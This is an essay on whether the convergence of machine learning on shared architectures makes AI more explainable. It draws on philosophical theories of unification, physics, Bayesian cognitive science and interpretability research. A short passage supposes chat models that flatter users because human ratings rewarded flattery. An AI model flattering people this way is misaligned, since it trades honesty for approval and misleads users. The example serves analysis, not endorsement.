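# Does unifying learning methods make AI systems easier or harder to understand?

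## How unification can explain

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers learn from data instead of following rules that people wrote for them. Researchers once used different methods for vision, language, speech and control. They now rely largely on neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units, and on a few training recipes. Most of these networks also have similar *architectures*, an architecture being the fixed layout of a network's computations. This convergence could help people understand AI systems, because what they learn about one might apply to the rest. But networks with the same layout could still work in different ways inside.

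The claim that a single architecture or training recipe makes AI systems easier to understand rests on an older idea, that scientists explain things by accounting for many of them with a few principles. Philosophers have argued over that idea for fifty years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the modern debate about scientific explanation begins with Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who in 1948 defined an explanation as a valid deduction of the thing to be explained from true premises that include at least one law of nature. This definition is too broad. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the position of the sun and the laws of optics, and the deduction explains the shadow's length. But one can also deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow, and nobody thinks the shadow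 explains the pole's height.

Some philosophers, especially Wesley Salmon, concluded that explaining something means tracing its causes. The unificationists kept Hempel's deductive model of explanation but focused on the system each deduction belongs to.

### Fewer brute facts

Michael Friedman gave the view its first precise form in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974). His main example was the kinetic theory of gases. Before it, physicists had to accept as separate facts that gases roughly obey the Boyle-Charles law relating pressure, volume and temperature, that they obey Graham's law of diffusion, and that they have the heat capacities they have. All three follow if a gas consists of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Those laws also yield Kepler's laws for the planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies. For Friedman, the essence of scientific explanation was reducing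 the number of independent facts we have to take as given.

Laws are hard to count because the same content can be written as one sentence or several. Two laws become one sentence if we join them with "and". Conversely, any law S that implies P is equivalent to the pair "P" and "if P then S", so one law can be counted as two or more. Friedman therefore counted only sentences that are *independently acceptable*, which roughly means that someone could have enough evidence to accept one without having enough to accept the other. "If P then S" usually fails this test because our only ground for it is S. A law is atomic, meaning that it states a single fact, if no pair of independently acceptable sentences is equivalent to it. On Friedman's definition, a law explains another only if it is atomic, entails the other, and has at least two consequences that we could accept on separate grounds.

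Philip Kitcher replied in 1976 that this rules out good explanations. The Boyle-Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics together explain how an ideal gas behaves when it expands without exchanging heat. Physicists have separate evidence for the two laws, so their conjunction is not atomic and cannot explain anything under Friedman's definition.

Most philosophers thought the objection was fatal, but Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?* (2017), thought it could be answered. They drop the demand that only atomic laws explain and instead require that the premises *relevantly* entail the conclusion, meaning that for every non-logical term in the premises, some replacement would make the deduction invalid. "F and G" entails "F", but no replacement for G would make that deduction invalid, so a conjunction never explains its own parts. The two gas laws can still explain the expansion,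 because the deduction needs both.

Roche and Sober then raised a worse problem. Suppose that a law L3 entails two others, L1 and L2. One physicist has separate evidence for all three, while a second has evidence only for L3 and inferred the other two from it. On Friedman's definition, L3 explains L1 for the first physicist but not for the second, although the laws and the deduction are the same. It doesn't help to count two sentences as independently acceptable whenever somebody *could* have evidence for one and not the other. "All ravens are black" would then split into "all male ravens are black" and "all other ravens are black", each of which could have support that the whole law lacks. Every generalisation splits in this way, so none would be atomic and none would explain anything. The number of brute facts therefore either depends on what evidence the person counting has or is meaningless.

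### The same argument, again and again

Kitcher's theory keeps Friedman's motive but changes the unit that scientists economise on to patterns of argument. *Explanatory Unification* (Kitcher 1981) set out a first version, and *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (Kitcher 1989) gave the fullest one.

An argument pattern consists of a schematic argument, *filling instructions* and a *classification*. A schematic argument is a sequence of what Kitcher calls schematic sentences, in which dummy letters replace some of the words. For example, "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anaemia" becomes "Organisms homozygous for A develop P" (homozygous organisms carry two copies of the same gene variant, or allele). The filling instructions are rules for replacing the letters, here with the name of an allele for A and the name of a trait for P. The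 classification identifies which lines of the argument are premises, which lines follow from which, and by what rules.

Kitcher's example is Mendelian genetics. The pattern starts with a dominant allele A and a recessive allele a. Individuals with AA or Aa have one trait, and those with aa have another. Each member of a family tree has a combination of these alleles, and a parent passes on either of its two alleles with probability ½. The rules of probability then give the expected proportions in the next generation. If both parents are Aa, a quarter of the offspring should be AA, half Aa and a quarter aa, so three quarters should show the dominant trait. A geneticist can use the same pattern for the colour of peas or for an inherited disease, changing only the names of the alleles and traits.

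Much depends on a pattern's *stringency*, Kitcher's term for how demanding it is. One pattern is more stringent than another if its filling instructions permit fewer substitutions, or if it spells out intermediate steps that the other leaves open. Mendel's pattern accepts only alleles and traits, and it fixes the probability at ½, so a family tree can fail to fit it. Patterns range from those so loose that every argument is an instance to those so tight that they have only one instance.

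Let K be everything that scientists accept at a given time. There are many ways to deduce some members of K from others. A set of deductions unifies K better the more conclusions it reaches, the fewer patterns it uses, and the more stringent those patterns are. The set that unifies K best is the *explanatory store*, and a deduction explains its conclusion only if it belongs to that store. Patterns can't be applied selectively, so anyone who uses one to explain the orbit of Mars must also accept the matching deduction for Venus. Kitcher did not say how to weigh the three criteria against each other, and he allowed that some comparisons between sets might have no definite winner.

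### A pattern that fits anything

The third criterion, stringency, is needed to rule out a trivial case. The single pattern "α, therefore α", where α may be any accepted statement, yields every statement in K. No rival could use fewer patterns or yield more of K, yet this pattern explains nothing. The theory excludes it only because it has no stringency at all.

A remark that often passes for an explanation in machine learning is that a network does something because training lowered its loss. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to reduce the loss, a score of its errors on the training examples. Written as a pattern, the remark has three lines: training changed network N so as to lower loss L; doing B lowered L; therefore N does B. The filling instructions permit any network, any loss and any behaviour, so the pattern covers translation,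 arithmetic and flattery, and it would have fit just as well if the network had done the opposite of B.

The second line is the weak point. If the only reason to believe that B lowered the loss is that the trained network does B, the pattern amounts to "α, therefore α". The line also doesn't show how the network works, since a network that adds by carrying digits and one that looks up memorised sums have both lowered their loss.

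The pattern is more stringent if researchers work out which behaviour the loss favours before they look at the network. A language model trained with the usual loss for predicting the next word does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If one word follows a certain phrase 70 per cent of the time, the model should give it a probability of about 0.7, and 0.95 would count against the explanation. This version is somewhat stringent about outputs, but it doesn't explain the parts inside the model. The same test applies to proposals to put many training methods under one equation.

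However, Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, shows that stringency alone does not rule out self-explanation. For any respectable pattern, one can list its conclusions and write a new pattern, "α, therefore α", with the instruction that α must come from that list. The new pattern reaches exactly the same conclusions and is at least as stringent as the original. Kitcher had anticipated this problem in 1981 and added a rule that a pattern's unification is spurious if looser filling instructions would let it yield any sentence. Gijsbers finds the rule too strong because it bans plain logical inference, such as explaining that a rose is red because John planted it and John plants only red roses. The rule is also too weak. It allows "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon", because even the loosest filling instructions would yield only sentences about something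 being bigger than the moon. The loss explanation passes for the same reason when its user picks B from a list of what the network already does.

Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert closed the gap in 1994 by counting premises as well as patterns. In their scoring system, which Gijsbers judges the better theory of unification, an observation adds a point when it follows from something more basic, and a new basic hypothesis subtracts more than one point. Circular arguments add no points because they remove nothing from the list of basic facts. The loss explanation also scores badly. For each behaviour it removes from the list, it adds the claim that this behaviour lowered the loss, so its total is positive only when the researcher can derive those claims from the training data.

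### Shadows and the direction of causes

Kitcher also had to handle the flagpole case without appealing to causes, because he wanted to derive causal claims from unification. We already explain the sizes of things, from towers to mountain ranges, by how they originated and how they have changed since. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us more patterns but no new conclusions. Replacing the first pattern with the second would lose conclusions, since many objects cast no shadow.

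An opponent can reply that an unlit tower still *would* cast a shadow of a certain length if someone lit it, as would a pane of glass if coated, or the lining of an embryo's gut if unrolled under a lamp. Kitcher answers that this joins unrelated properties with "or" and treats them as one. Patterns may use only *projectable* terms, those for which finding the property in some cases gives reason to expect it in others. Restated in projectable terms, the shadow pattern splits into many patterns and so unifies less than its rival. Terms for describing neural networks must also be projectable. If "feature detector" means only whatever a given component happens to do, finding one in one network gives no reason to expect one in another.

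The reply handles shadows better than the direction of time. Eric Barnes pointed out in 1992 that Newton's laws let us deduce the planets' future positions and velocities from their present ones, or the present ones from the future ones, with the same kinds of premise. The two sets of deductions unify equally well, yet we take the present to cause the future. Gijsbers extends the point to Kitcher's own example by inventing an "end-and-regression" pattern, which derives an object's earlier size from its final state and the changes it went through. This pattern covers as much as Kitcher's. Gijsbers also notes that Kitcher's first reply assumes we know the history of every object. If we know a pole's shadow but not how the pole was made, the shadow pattern does add a conclusion.

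Unificationists have answered in several ways. One response, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to accept that fundamental physics has no explanatory direction, though this was not Kitcher's position. Mulnix defends Kitcher's theory against Barnes in *Explanatory Unification and Scientific Understanding*. Schurz and Lambert give a bonus to arguments that run from cause to effect. That works, but it concedes Barnes and Gijsbers's point by bringing in causal direction from outside the theory.

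The objection has a counterpart in neural networks. The input produces internal activity, which produces the output. A researcher who has recorded the activity and the output can often fit one equation that predicts the output from the activity and another that recovers the activity from the output, and the two may summarise the recordings equally well. To find out which influences the other, the researcher has to change the activity and see how the output responds. Interpretability researchers do this with activation patching, in which they replace the activity of one part of the network with that part's activity on another input.

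### Unifying without explaining, and the reverse

Gijsbers argues more broadly that unification is neither sufficient nor necessary for explanation. Against sufficiency, suppose that all we know of a vanished town is a list of its residents, with each one's clubs and whether he was bald, and that every member of the Rotary Club was bald. We can then derive many entries from the generalisation "All Rotary members are bald". If the club is large enough, this increases unification on both Kitcher's measure and Schurz and Lambert's. But joining the club didn't make anyone bald, so the generalisation doesn't explain the members' baldness.

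The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Suppose every chat model in a survey flatters its users, and all of them are transformers, an architecture that uses attention to pass information between positions in a text. Suppose they also all learned from human ratings that rewarded flattery. "Transformers flatter" would unify the survey's findings, but the architecture might have as little to do with the flattery as the Rotary Club had with baldness.

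Gijsbers argues that an explanation need not unify, using an example of Schurz's. You are at your desk on the third floor when a colleague, Peter, falls past the window. The explanation is that the fire brigade is testing a jumping sheet. Schurz held that an explanation must start from something less in need of explanation than the event itself. But if the test makes the fall very likely, the fall cannot be much less probable than the test. We have then explained one odd event by another that is about as odd, and our picture of the world is no more unified than before. Roche and Sober give a simpler example, in which a rose and a fire hydrant are both red and the correct explanation gives each an unrelated cause. Two networks might likewise have the same skill for different reasons, and an accurate explanation would then treat them separately.

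On this view, unification's remaining role is to help us decide what to believe. Gijsbers holds that it matters to explanation only insofar as it gives us a reason to accept the premises. Roche and Sober suspect that much of its appeal comes from confusing the question of which hypotheses deserve belief with the question of which facts explain which.

Bangu, in *Scientific explanation and understanding* (2017), grants that most philosophers think the causal account of explanation has won, but tries to revive unificationism in a revised form that includes the causal account as a component. Bangu is motivated by Friedman's question of how replacing one puzzling phenomenon with another could add to our total understanding of the world. In the revised account, unification counts as explanatory only when it involves *ontological reduction*, which means showing that what seemed to be two kinds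 of thing are really one. Maxwell's identification of light with electromagnetic radiation therefore explains, while Maxwell's laws connecting electricity with magnetism unify without explaining. Bangu admits that this sounds odd but accepts it.

The restriction is useful, and it is close to a distinction that matters for AI. *Formal unification* brings several things under one equation or architecture without showing that the same causes are at work in them. *Shared-mechanism unification* shows that the same parts, doing the same work, produce several different results. The Rotary list is only formal unification, as are many of the cases that led Margaret Morrison to separate unification from explanation in the history of science. Gijsbers's argument against sufficiency does little to weaken shared-mechanism unification, because anyone who asserts it is making a causal claim and must support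 it with causal evidence. But requiring that evidence means giving up Kitcher's ambition to derive causes from unification alone.

### Does complexity make a network less explainable?

Philosophers have applied these theories directly to neural networks. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that networks don't become less explainable as they become more complex and accurate, contrary to a common view in medical AI. They consider four accounts of explanation: Hempel's deductive and statistical accounts, Salmon's causal account, and the more recent mechanist account, on which one explains a phenomenon by listing the entities and activities that bring it about. On all four, an explanation is still an explanation after complexity is added. For example, if a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from a hundred smaller laws that jointly entail that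 law. The longer deduction is harder to follow, so complexity harms *understanding*. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that people find easier to understand.

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022), accepts all four verdicts but points to a missing fifth account, on which explaining is unifying. On that account, the number of premises is part of what makes something an explanation, so complexity does count against it. Prasetya applies Kitcher's criteria to the example Erasmus and colleagues used, a network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. The network does well on stringency, because only numbers that encode the image's pixels may fill the dummy letters. It does poorly on range, because it only classifies breast images. It fails on economy, because deducing its output requires the weight of every connection in a network with seventeen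 convolution layers, and each weight is a further premise. Prasetya concludes that such networks are explainable in the first four senses but not in the fifth.

The number of premises is open to dispute. Prasetya rightly rejects joining all the weights into one long sentence, but Kitcher counts patterns and leaves particulars to the filling instructions. An astronomer who applies Newton's laws to a new planet fills in its mass and position without adding any laws. If weights are fillings too, then nearly every layer of nearly every network is an instance of one short schema: multiply the inputs by weights, add the results, and apply a fixed function. This single pattern covers mammograms, speech and text, but it isn't stringent, because with a free choice of weights it fits almost any relation between inputs and outputs. Fixing the weights makes the pattern stringent, but then it covers only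 one network and needs all of that network's weights. A shared architecture alone therefore doesn't provide both breadth and stringency.

Newer systems can handle a much wider range of tasks than a mammogram classifier. A language model, for example, can translate, write code and do arithmetic with one set of weights. Prasetya's conclusion also depends on there being no smaller set of principles that yields the weights, which is an empirical question for a general model. A short list of internal parts could provide much of a unifying explanation in Kitcher's sense if those parts do the same work in many tasks, but no such list exists if every task uses its own parts.

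Part of the disagreement is over how to define explanation. Erasmus and colleagues treat simplicity and related qualities as virtues that make one explanation preferable to another, and deny that a lack of them makes anything unexplainable. Prasetya includes economy in the definition. This difference matters little to someone choosing between two accounts of the same network, because economy counts in the choice either way.

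### One virtue among several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from that choice. Their subject is mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained network by finding the internal parts and steps that cause its behaviour. Before any virtue counts, an explanation has to be valid: it must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, make testable predictions, and trace a causal chain step by step. Unification comes in afterwards, as one reason among others to prefer one valid explanation to another. They define it for an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ:

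Unif(E) = the expected value of log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ) ]

The numerator is the probability of all the observations together under E, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the observations were independent. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a network that can do task 1, and half produce one that can do task 2. If both skills come from a single part under E, they always occur together. The probability that a run produces both is then ½, compared with ½ × ½ = ¼ if the skills were independent, so the ratio is 2 and the score is one bit. If the skills come from two separate parts that arise independently under E, the ratio is 1 and the score is zero.

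The measure gives sensible scores to only some of the earlier examples. "Training lowered the loss" allows any behaviour, so it ties no observation to any other and scores zero. But the Rotary generalisation scores above zero, because it ties each resident's club membership to his baldness. Under it, a Rotary member is certain to be bald, while other residents may or may not be. An explanation that traced both skills to the same batch of training data and mentioned no shared part would also score above zero. The formula measures whether observations are connected under E, regardless of why, which is a good reason for Ayonrinde and Jaburi to ask for a causal chain first.

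They also rank other virtues above it when choosing between explanations, the most important being simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that nobody had when the explanation was formed) and being *hard to vary*. An explanation E is hard to vary when no small edit increases log Acc(E) − k(E), its accuracy on a log scale minus its complexity. The loose version of the loss explanation is very easy to vary, because it fits the new case just as well as the old one when B is replaced with its opposite. Virtues can also conflict. A single description of two slightly different mechanisms may be simpler and more unified than two descriptions, but less accurate about both.

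Ayonrinde and Jaburi give low marks for unification to the field's main tools, sparse autoencoders and circuits. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a few active *features* at a time, where a feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something a person can name. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that carries out one task. Researchers mostly study circuits one at a time, and an account of two related tasks gets no extra credit for finding parts that both use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would like explanations built from units that recur across tasks within a model and across models. Their example is the induction head, an attention component that continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed it the last time. Models appear to reuse induction heads in many tasks.

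## Shared mathematics without a shared cause

Physics is known for its unified theories, so it is a good place to check whether a theory that joins two things also explains them. Margaret Morrison's *Unifying Scientific Theories* (2000) examines cases from nineteenth- and twentieth-century physics and from evolutionary biology, and concludes that unification and explanation often have little to do with each other. Scientists can often write two theories as one because of a mathematical structure that need not show how or why anything happens.

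Morrison distinguishes *reductive* unity, in which a theory shows that two classes of phenomena are really the same kind of thing, from *synthetic* unity, in which one framework describes both classes but leaves them distinct. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, from the 1860s, has some of each. It showed that light is an electromagnetic wave, but it left electricity and magnetism as two separate fields. Maxwell's equations relate these fields much as Newton's second law relates force to acceleration, without implying that they are the same thing.

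Einstein complained about the two fields in 1905, as Tim Maudlin relates in *On the Unification of Physics* (1996). The same current flows in a wire loop whether you push a magnet towards the loop or push the loop towards the magnet at the same speed. Yet physicists using Maxwell's theory gave the two currents different causes. A moving magnet has an electric field around it, which drives the current, but a magnet at rest has none, so the current had to come from a force on the charges as the loop carried them along. Special relativity removed the difference by replacing the two fields with a single field, whose division into electric and magnetic parts depends on the observer's motion. That made the unity of electricity and magnetism reductive, forty years after Maxwell's theory.

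In *Critical Discussion of Unifying Scientific Theories* (2001), F. A. Muller was puzzled that Morrison credits Maxwell with both reductive and synthetic unity, then uses his theory to show that synthetic unity can occur without reductive unity. The two claims are compatible if Maxwell's theory reductively unified light with electromagnetic waves but only synthetically unified electricity with magnetism.

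Muller's main objection is that Morrison's argument against Friedman uses "explain" in two senses. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that a medium, the aether, carried light and electromagnetic forces. Maxwell believed in an aether but thought the evidence could not decide between rival theories of how it worked, so he had no mechanical account of how electromagnetic effects travel. Morrison concludes that his theory unified without explaining, and counts this against Friedman. Muller replies that Maxwell's theory does explain in Friedman's sense, because it reduces many facts to fewer, even though it doesn't describe the machinery behind the phenomena, as Morrison's sense requires. Muller adds that Morrison's standard would also rule out the earlier, separate theories of light and electricity as explanations, since they faced the same choice among aethers, and that Morrison's book deliberately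 leaves explanation undefined.

Muller is right that the Maxwell case doesn't refute Friedman. But Muller grants that a theory can reduce the number of independent facts while leaving the mechanism unknown. The mechanism is what matters to someone who wants to know what a neural network will do if an engineer removes one of its parts.

### One theory with two strengths

The electroweak theory of Sheldon Glashow, Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam covers electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. In *The Unification of Electromagnetism with the Weak Force*, Langacker and Mann (1989) called it a triumph comparable to Maxwell's. In *Unification in Physics*, Morrison (2013) treats it as a case of synthetic unity.

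It is a gauge theory, which means it starts from changes to the mathematical description of particles that do not alter any prediction. These changes form a group, meaning that combining two of them or reversing one gives another change in the same collection. Each independent kind of change comes with a field and a force-carrying particle. The group U(1) works like the turns of a disk about its centre, which are all of one kind, so U(1) has one particle. The group SU(2) works much like the turns of a sphere, which can spin about three independent axes, so SU(2) has three.

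The electroweak theory uses both groups, and physicists write the combination as SU(2)×U(1). Maudlin shows that the multiplication sign says little about whether the groups are deeply connected. One can treat a disk and a sphere as a single object whose state consists of both their orientations. The rotations of this object form a product group, although turning the disk does nothing to the sphere. One can combine any two groups this way, "even if they have no interesting structure in common". Because SU(2) and U(1) are independent, each has its own coupling constant, g for SU(2) and g′ for U(1), which sets the strength of its force. The mathematics allows any value for either constant.

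The connection between the forces comes from *mixing*. SU(2) brings two charged particles, W⁺ and W⁻, and a neutral one that we can call X. U(1) brings another neutral particle, Y. Neither X nor Y matches a particle that physicists observe. To agree with experiments, the theory has to treat the photon, which carries electromagnetism, and the Z particle, which carries part of the weak force, as mixtures of the two:

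photon = Y cos θ + X sin θ

Z = X cos θ − Y sin θ

The mixing angle θ satisfies tan θ = g′/g. Physicists can't derive it from the theory and have to measure it. The measured value of sin²θ is about 0.23, which makes θ about 29 degrees and g′ about 0.55 times g. The University of Texas notes *Electroweak Theory* give the unit of electric charge as e = g sin θ = g′ cos θ, which is about 0.48 times g. Physicists can therefore describe the theory with e and θ instead of g and g′, but they still have to measure two numbers.

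The physicist Howard Georgi, whom Maudlin quotes, called this unification "partial at best" for that reason. Georgi and Glashow tried to derive both forces, along with the strong nuclear force, from a single group, SU(5), that is not a product of smaller ones. The mixing angle would then follow from the theory, which gave sin²θ as about 0.20. Weinberg found this encouraging because the measured value was 0.23, but the simplest version of the theory seems not to work. The standard model of particle physics instead adds the strong force by multiplying in another group, SU(3), without any mixing. Richard Feynman called SU(3)×SU(2)×U(1) "three theories" when a historian asked him what his name for it was.

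The electroweak theory does more than combine two theories on paper. The physics blog post *Unification That Does Something* (4 gravitons, 2020) separates mathematical unification, which describes different things in the same language, from physical unification, which has consequences in the world. Mixing has such consequences. It fixes how strongly the Z interacts with other particles once g and g′ are known, and experimenters at CERN found the W and Z particles in 1983. Maudlin also points out that nobody can write an adequate theory of the weak force without including the ingredients of electromagnetism. Physicists had not set out to unify the two forces, but found this theory while looking for one that worked for the weak force.

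Morrison's point is therefore correct about the product group but less so about the mixing. The group would be equally good mathematics if the disk and the sphere were unrelated. The claim that the photon and the Z consist of the same two ingredients is physical and could have been false. Even so, the theory joins the two forces by adding the Higgs field, which is not itself unified with them. A gauge theory on its own gives every force carrier zero mass, and a force with massless carriers reaches much further than the weak force does, so the theory needs the Higgs field to give the W and Z their masses.

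Muller suggests a general test for measuring the gain. A theory unifies two others if it accommodates the models of both with fewer free parameters (numbers the theory does not fix) than the two need in total. In the electroweak case, two numbers determine the strengths of three interactions, those of the photon, the W and the Z, so one fewer number is needed. The full count is harder because, as Maudlin notes, no workable separate theory of the weak force existed for comparison.

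### A rule for combining sight and touch

In the electroweak theory, a physical connection accompanies the shared mathematics. In Bayesian cognitive science, the mathematics has spread much further than any known connection between the phenomena it describes. Researchers in this field use Bayes' theorem to model perception, learning and decisions as inference from uncertain evidence. Under the theorem, the probability of a hypothesis given some data is proportional to its probability before the data (the *prior*) times the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true (the *likelihood*). Advocates often praise the approach for unifying the study of the mind. Colombo and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Cognitive Science, Unification, and Explanation* (2017), examine that claim through one of the approach's best-studied applications, the combination of two sources of information about the same thing.

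Suppose you are holding a block and looking at it, and want to judge its height S. Sight gives an estimate v and touch gives an estimate t. Both are noisy. Over many trials, the estimates from sight scatter around the true height in a bell curve with variance σᵥ², and those from touch do the same with variance σₜ². Assume also that the errors of the two senses are independent and that all heights were equally likely beforehand. The prior is then a constant that we can ignore, and the probability of a height S given both estimates is proportional to the product of two bell curves:

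P(S | v, t) ∝ exp[ −(v − S)² / 2σᵥ² − (t − S)² / 2σₜ² ]

The best estimate is the value of S that makes the exponent largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (v − S)/σᵥ² + (t − S)/σₜ² = 0, and solving for S gives

S = wᵥv + wₜt, where wᵥ = (1/σᵥ²) / (1/σᵥ² + 1/σₜ²) and wₜ = 1 − wᵥ

The *reliability* of a sense is one divided by its variance, and each sense's weight is its share of the total reliability. The reliability of the combined estimate is the sum of the two senses' reliabilities, so its variance σ² satisfies 1/σ² = 1/σᵥ² + 1/σₜ².

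For example, let the variance be 1 for sight and 4 for touch. The reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, which add up to 1.25. Sight gets a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and touch gets 0.2. If the block looks 50 millimetres tall and feels 55, the best estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 = 51. The combined variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, lower than for either sense alone. A plain average of the two estimates would have a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using sight alone.

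Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested the rule in 2002. Participants judged which of two objects, presented one after the other, was taller, using sight, touch or both. One object had a fixed height and the other varied. Ernst and Banks used the single-sense trials to measure how variable each person's judgements were by touch and by sight, with different amounts of noise in the image. They then used the rule to predict how people would judge height with both senses. The predicted variance was very close to the observed variance. People relied mostly on sight when the image was clear and shifted towards touch as it became noisier.

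This is a stringent pattern in Kitcher's sense, because the single-sense trials fix the weights before the combined trials begin. A person who always trusted sight, or always took the plain average, would have been evidence against it.

### How far the equation reaches

The same equation fits many other tasks. David Alais and David Burr applied it to the ventriloquist effect, in which speech seems to come from a moving mouth instead of its true source. David Knill and Jeffrey Saunders applied it to judging the slant of a surface from its texture and from the difference between the two eyes' views. Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert had people reach for a target without seeing their hand. Once, halfway through the movement, a cursor briefly showed the hand's position, shifted sideways by a random amount. The blurrier this glimpse, the more participants relied on the average shift they had learned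 from earlier trials, as the equation predicts when past experience takes the place of a second sense.

The equation also applies to groups of people. Robert Sorkin and colleagues asked groups of three to ten people to decide together whether a faint signal was present in a display. A model that weighted each person's judgement by their reliability predicted the groups' performance well. Performance fell in larger groups, which the researchers attributed to individuals making less effort. Bahrami and colleagues found that pairs of people also came close to the ideal if their perceptual abilities were similar, but not if they were different. The results for pairs with different abilities better fitted a model in which the less reliable partner gets too much weight.

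A discussion among ten people and the activity of neurons in one head have almost no working parts in common, so fitting the same equation to both can't show that they share a mechanism. Colombo and Hartmann conclude that the unification comes from the mathematics. The derivation needs only independent errors and bell curves, so it applies to anything that meets those conditions, whatever it is made of. The experimenters also mostly avoided claims about mechanism. Alais and Burr wrote that they could "only guess at the mechanism involved", and Knill and Saunders treated the visual system as a black box.

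In the terms used for neural networks, the cue rule is a formal unification. It is a much better one than saying that a network behaves as it does because training lowered its loss, since the cue rule makes risky predictions about behaviour. But it doesn't identify the parts that produce that behaviour.

Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, go further and argue that the Bayesian approach isn't simpler or more unifying than its rivals. Several other formal systems can represent uncertainty, including some that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact values. Researchers have put less work into these systems, and Bayesian models are appealing partly because statistics and machine learning supply well-developed tools for them. The success of Bayesian models is therefore a poor reason to believe that the brain literally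 calculates with probabilities.

### From behaviour to neurons

Colombo and Hartmann still think that the cue rule can help researchers find mechanisms. If one model predicts behaviour in many tasks, it is reasonable to start by looking for neurons whose activity has the same form. Christopher Fetsch and colleagues did this with macaque monkeys, which had to judge whether they were moving to the left or right from what they saw and from their sense of balance. The researchers recorded single neurons in a brain area that receives both signals, and modelled each neuron's response to the two cues together as a weighted sum of its responses to each cue alone:

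f(both) = A(balance) × f(balance) + A(sight) × f(sight)

Here f is the neuron's firing rate and each A is a weight. The cue rule suggested that the weights would change with the reliability of the visual signal, and they did.

The rule can also draw attention to properties of neurons that might otherwise look unimportant. A neuron fires a different number of times each time the same stimulus appears, with a variance roughly equal to the average. Wei Ji Ma and colleagues showed in 2006 that this kind of noise lets a population of neurons represent a probability distribution, and that combining cues then only requires adding up activity. In an idealised version, the number of spikes from a population is proportional to the reliability of its signal. If the neurons for sight fire 80 times and those for touch fire 20 times, pooling the spikes gives sight a weight of 0.8 without the brain having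 to calculate it.

Finally, Colombo and Hartmann argue that the rule can be evidence for one mechanism over another. In Barry Stein and Alex Meredith's older account, when neurons that combine the senses receive two signals together, their response is generally larger than the sum of their responses to each signal alone. In Ma and colleagues' account, the response generally equals that sum. Experiments have found both patterns. Colombo and Hartmann think Ma and colleagues' account deserves more credence when the direct evidence is balanced, because it agrees with a model that already fits many behaviours.

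Critics have raised two difficulties. If a Bayesian model narrows the search for a mechanism, it must already carry some information about that mechanism. It would then be a partial mechanistic explanation, which undermines the separation that Colombo and Hartmann started from. A more serious problem is that going from behaviour to neurons leaves researchers with many choices, such as whether a weight in the equation corresponds to something in a single neuron or in a whole population, and where in the brain to look for it. Different choices lead to mechanisms that contradict each other but produce the same behaviour.

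The experiments on cue combination contain an example. In Ma and colleagues' model, the connections between neurons have fixed strengths, and a noisy image counts for less because it makes the visual neurons fire less. Fetsch and colleagues found instead that the weights on the inputs changed with the noise. Either arrangement can give sight a weight of 0.8 when the image is clear and a lower one when it isn't. Colombo and Hartmann credit the cue rule with helping Fetsch and colleagues see how to revise Ma's model. That is a fair reason to use such rules to generate hypotheses. But the recordings from neurons showed that the model needed revising, and further agreement between the rule and behaviour would not have shown this.

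### Does the case carry over to machine learning?

In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) ask whether the usual reasons for valuing unified science apply to machine learning's convergence on one architecture. They describe two waves of convergence. In the first, from about 2015, neural networks replaced most other methods in vision and language, and engineers largely stopped hand-designing the features that models used. In the second, transformers replaced the separate kinds of network that each field had preferred.

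One reason to unify is a shared ontology, meaning that the phenomena consist of the same basic things, as all matter consists of the same few kinds of particle. For machine learning, Fishman and Hancox-Li take this to be the claim that artificial networks and human brains share a structure, and they reject it. In 1998, Randall O'Reilly listed six minimum requirements for a biologically inspired network. Artificial networks met two of them at the time and have made little progress since. Researchers have also passed up easy ways to make networks more like brains. In real neurons, the branches that receive signals transform them before the cell adds them up, and copying this would often mean changing only one line of code. The transformer, which had no biological inspiration, displaced convolutional networks, whose design came from studies of the visual cortex.

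This verdict leaves open whether two artificial networks, or two skills within one network, depend on the same internal parts, which is the question that matters most for understanding AI systems. They could do so even if nothing similar exists in a brain.

They think a common architecture might explain why AI and human intelligence resemble each other, but only if networks were more like brains. It might also explain how networks generalise to new data. Every learning method has *inductive biases*, tendencies to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, and a theory of the biases that transformers share would explain a great deal. In 2022 theorists had no such theory even for much simpler networks.

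The remaining possibility is that a single model succeeds at many tasks because it uses the same mechanisms in all of them. Fishman and Hancox-Li borrow a scale from a 2021 Stanford report by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. The scale runs from "one model", which applies a limited set of mechanisms across tasks, such as those for comparing quantities or assigning meanings to words, to "many models", a collection of separate mechanisms in the same network. Explaining how a model does one task helps to explain the others if the model is near the "one model" end, but researchers have to start again with each task if it is near the "many models" end. Fishman and Hancox-Li judged it "unclear at present" where existing models lay.

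Unification also has mixed effects on parsimony. One architecture for everything is simpler than ten, but a model that covers more domains is usually more complex than a model built for one of them. Examples from natural science seldom involve this trade-off. Newton's laws, for instance, did not become more complex when physicists applied them to the tides. It is also unclear how the argument for parsimony would apply to AI models. Philosophers who favour simpler theories often do so because they think such theories are more likely to be true, but engineers select a network for its accurate predictions, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a transformer to be true.

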